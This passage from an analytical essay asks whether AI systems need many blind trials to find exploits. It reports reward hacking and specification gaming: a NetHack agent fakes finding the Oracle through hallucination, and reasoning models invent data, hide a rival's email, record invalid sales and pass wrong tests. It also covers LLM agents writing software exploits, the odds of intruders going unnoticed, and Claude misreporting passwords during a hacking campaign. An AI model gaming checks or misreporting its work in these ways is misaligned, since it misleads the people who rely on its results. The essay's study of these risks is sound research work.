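Prior knowledge can help even an agent that has none, by improving the reward it learns from. In one NetHack task, the agent must find the Oracle, a character more than five levels down. It receives a reward of 50 for finding her and nothing before that. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) report in *Motif* that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

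They made use of the short messages that NetHack displays on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as "The door opens." They collected messages from games that a standard agent had played at various stages of its training. Then they showed Llama 2, a language model, pairs of messages and asked which one it preferred. A second network learned to give each message a value *r*, so that the probability of the language model preferring message *a* to message *b* was

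*e*ʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (*e*ʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + *e*ʳ⁽ᵇ⁾).

If one message has a value 1 higher than another, the language model should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. A new agent then received the value of each message it saw as a reward, on top of the reward for finding the Oracle. The value fell each time a message repeated within a game, and the researchers set low values to zero. The language model never played the game and had no information about which keys the agent could press. The agent learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning.

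With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of its games, but it almost never left the first level. In NetHack, a character who eats a dead yellow mould starts to hallucinate and sees monsters as other creatures. The agent learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then kill and eat it. It then stayed close to another monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the game displayed that monster as the Oracle, the task-checking software recorded a success.

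Agents trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle did not discover the exploit, because none of its early steps earns that reward. The exploit did not come from the language model either, which ranked messages about exploring and making progress above others. The agent learned to fight and survive from rewards for those messages, so it lived long enough to come across the exploit.

When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model without much changing the meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection and argue that pretrained models can make such failures worse.

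This was still blind search, because the agent didn't predict the effects of its actions, but the score contained knowledge about the game. Thompson and Layzell had to work out themselves how to reward a useful first step, whereas here a language model did much of that work. In a test on the game's ordinary score, the language model's preferences were useful even when Klissarov and colleagues gave it no information about how to play well. An attacker who doesn't understand a target might get graded feedback the same way, if the language model has some knowledge of that kind of target.

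The method still depended on fast trials. The standard agent that supplied the messages trained for a billion steps, which would take almost 32 years at one step a second. People have also written a great deal about NetHack, and the researchers checked beforehand that Llama 2 knew the game well enough.

### Exploits without a failed attempt

A language model can also act as the agent. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

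Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested how often such models engage in specification gaming. Their eight settings were:

| Setting | Task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then send them a link for rating the conversation | Leave out the link more often for hostile customers |
| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty description | Invent an answer to the empty one |
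| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hide an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Record an invalid sale to reach the quota |
| Easy programming | Write code that passes a set of tests, one of them wrong | Pass the wrong test as well |
| Hard programming | The same, with harder problems | The same |
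| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a wrong answer will score highly | Choose the wrong answer |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choose between a good action and a bad one with a high reward | Choose the bad action |

All the leading 2025 models in the study used exploits in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

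In several settings, a model could succeed without any failed attempts. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format. A blind searcher would have had to submit different answers to find out what the program accepted. In the multiple-choice settings, a model gave only one answer, so it could not learn from failure.

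These results are better evidence that models will use an exploit than that they can find one. The researchers deliberately included exploits that required little skill, and one setting told the model which wrong answer would score highly. Models would seldom have such clear information about the flaws in a real target.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning training by comparing four models with the earlier versions they were trained from. The reasoning-trained model used exploits more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. (A rise from 10 to 27 percent, for instance, is an increase of 170 percent.) The average increase was 301 percent in the programming and data-entry settings and 43 percent in the others. Greater skill may explain part of the increase, because the earlier versions sometimes didn't get far enough in the harder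 tasks for an exploit to be possible.

The researchers could not tell whether the models had learned exploits during training or whether training to reason has this effect by itself. This affects how to count trials. Reinforcement learning consists of a great many attempts, so if training rewarded exploits, a model that uses one at the first opportunity is relying on trials it made earlier on other tasks.

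Longer reasoning had a weaker effect, and it can lead a model either to find an exploit or to reject one. Six models used exploits more often with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but three of the differences were within the margin of error. Results also varied between settings. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also used exploits at least as often with no reasoning as with a high budget.

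Telling models not to use the specific exploit in a setting usually reduced how often they used it, though not to zero. Owners can give this instruction only for exploits they already know about.

### Unfamiliar games that count every action

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes its test of the same name, which measures more directly how many trials an agent needs. The test consists of small computer games that players have never seen before. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games so that players would rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects continue to exist and may bounce off one another.

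Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they used, and took the upper middle person as the baseline (third place out of four or five). If the baseline is *h* actions and an agent needs *a*, it scores

(*h* / *a*)².

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies that only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between them. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent on that level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 percent. The test stops an agent after five times the human median, so an agent that finishes at the limit scores about 4 percent. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents an unusually quick solution from dominating the result.

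The designers also made sure that blind search would fail. They ran random players for up to a million steps and required that none complete any level after the introductory one. They rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. A random player would therefore need at least 10,000 tries on average to win a level, while most people solve a whole game in a few minutes.

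When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, up from a previous record of 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports a score of 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 by December.

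Astra's 62.7 percent came from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes information between turns, and this one carries forward only the notes the model saves. In a second harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra scored up to 99.9 percent. At its strongest reasoning setting in that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

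Astra did this by building a world model. In its notes, it described the objects in a game and the rules for how they interacted, then used these descriptions to plan several moves ahead. When ARC Prize also let it write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze, another to predict patrol movements, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that brute-force methods still need many more actions than people do. Leading language models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

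The two harnesses also show how much an agent's performance depends on what it keeps from each trial. With the same model in its strongest reasoning setting, the score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 percent when the model kept its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had passed the first level. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress the record of a long game. An agent that forgets why a move failed may repeat the mistake, however much it knew at the start.

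### Familiar and unfamiliar rules

The games' designers meant to exclude specialised knowledge, but they may not have fully succeeded. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The article cites Witness, a private test of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game with common rules, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

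Prior knowledge can almost eliminate the need to explore a familiar target but help little on an unusual one. An earlier experiment with instructions from people had a similar result. Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build a harness around Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent with the harness. On another game, it scored 0 either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such help doesn't carry over reliably to new games.

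Astra's low action counts also required a lot of computing. Its run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game. The human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Spending this much to save actions may make little sense in games, where an extra action has little consequence, but an attacker might pay $475 for extra reasoning if each failed attempt on a target risked exposure.

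However, the games let players recover from mistakes. Human testers could restart a level at any time, and ARC Prize's instructions for developers specify that the only valid action after a loss is a reset, which lets the player try again from the same starting position. The rules are also deterministic, so a move that worked once will work again in the same situation. The test shows that an agent can learn an unfamiliar system from few actions when mistakes are reversible, but not that it could have avoided every serious mistake on its first attempt.

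### Reading and testing a real program

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes a test on QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS. Heelan gave the flaw to agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to write working exploits for it in six scenarios with different goals and protections.

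The agents produced more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Each agent had ten runs, and most of the challenges took less than an hour. Heelan limited runs to 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. For the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and a little over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, and the total with the other runs he had started alongside it was about $150.

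There was no public exploit of the flaw for the agents to copy. They read the source code, examined the program as it ran, and used trial and error. Blind search is only part of this process. Unlike a fuzzer, an agent that can read the code and inspect the program's state has a good chance of learning why an attempt failed, and can change the relevant part before trying again.

The agents also had extensive prior knowledge. Heelan reports that they discovered no new general weakness in the protections, but found a new way to combine known gaps that human experts also use. They therefore did much of the work that a fuzzer usually leaves to a person.

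Failed attempts used only time and tokens. Each run could include many trials because the agents worked on their own copy of the program and an automatic check showed whether an exploit worked. Heelan notes that QuickJS is at most a tenth as large and complex as the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox. His results suggest, but do not prove, that agents may soon be able to exploit those too.

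### When a wrong action ends the search

Heelan thinks his experiment is much less informative about the later tasks in an attack on a live network, such as moving from one machine to another, keeping access and removing data. An agent can prepare an exploit on its own computer, but some of the search these tasks require has to take place on the real network, where a single wrong action may alert the owner and end the operation.

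The risk of being noticed grows over a long operation. If an intruder has to take 20 actions and each has a 95 percent chance of passing unnoticed, the chance that all of them do is about 36 percent. With a 99 percent chance per action, this rises to 82 percent. Prior knowledge helps if it includes what normal activity looks like, but general knowledge may not cover what is normal at a particular company.

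Heelan suggests looking at legitimate work for evidence of whether AI agents could do an intruder's work. Engineers who keep large computer systems running face a problem similar to an intruder's, since one wrong command can delete a company's main database. If companies sold agents that did this job without people, the same models could probably do much of an intruder's work. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job, but he saw no reason to think it was impossible for models that were already automating programming.

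Some evidence comes from real attacks. Heelan mentions Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a group of hackers using its Claude models to attempt attacks on roughly 30 targets. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and reported that a small number of the attempts succeeded. Claude did most of the work, but people selected the targets and made the important decisions. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

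Failure at one target did not end the campaign, because the attackers could move on to another. Their dependence on Anthropic's service was a greater weakness, because the company noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. An attacker running a model on private computers would not have faced this risk. The case also provides little evidence of what an agent could have achieved alone, because the human operators contributed prior knowledge and judgement.

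### How far the reassurance reaches

These cases do little to weaken the claim about blind search. The NetHack agent came closest to searching blindly, but it relied on a language model for its score and a simulator for its trials. Astra predicted the effects of its moves, and Heelan's agents read their target's source code. The games in ARC-AGI-3 support the claim, since random play fails on levels that people and the best models solve with few actions.

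These cases weaken the reassurance that people might draw from the inefficiency of blind search. The original worry was that AI systems would find exploits in the real world, and many systems now in use can read, reason and remember what happened in earlier trials, so they don't have to guess at random. For these systems, the number of trials that blind search would need is at most an upper limit, and perhaps a very loose one.

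A sceptic can reply that most of these targets were digital and easy to retry. The games could be restarted, and Heelan's agents had a copy of the program. Software is also unusually well documented. Its source code describes exactly what it does, and people have published many accounts of earlier flaws. No comparable text describes how a particular factory's machinery behaves after 20 years of wear, or how one finance director reacts to an unexpected call. A general video model predicted a robot arm's movements poorly until it was trained on the robot's own attempts.

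This reply is strongest for unusual physical systems. It is weaker for people and institutions, because so much has been written about how they behave, and language models were persuasive before anyone trained them to be. It is also weak for a bank whose valuables are entries in a database, though some digital targets, such as Heelan's live networks, are also hard to retry.

An agent that has read everything ever published is still no better than a blind searcher at guessing a long random password, because the password does not appear in any text. Its knowledge can help it find a way around the password, such as a known flaw in the login software or an employee who might reveal the password. Each of these is a different target that requires its own number of queries.

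Public tests seldom measure that cost. Heelan asks AI companies to attack difficult real software in controlled tests and to publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they found, even if they found none. For a live target, they would also need to count the attempts on the target itself and how many would have raised an alarm.
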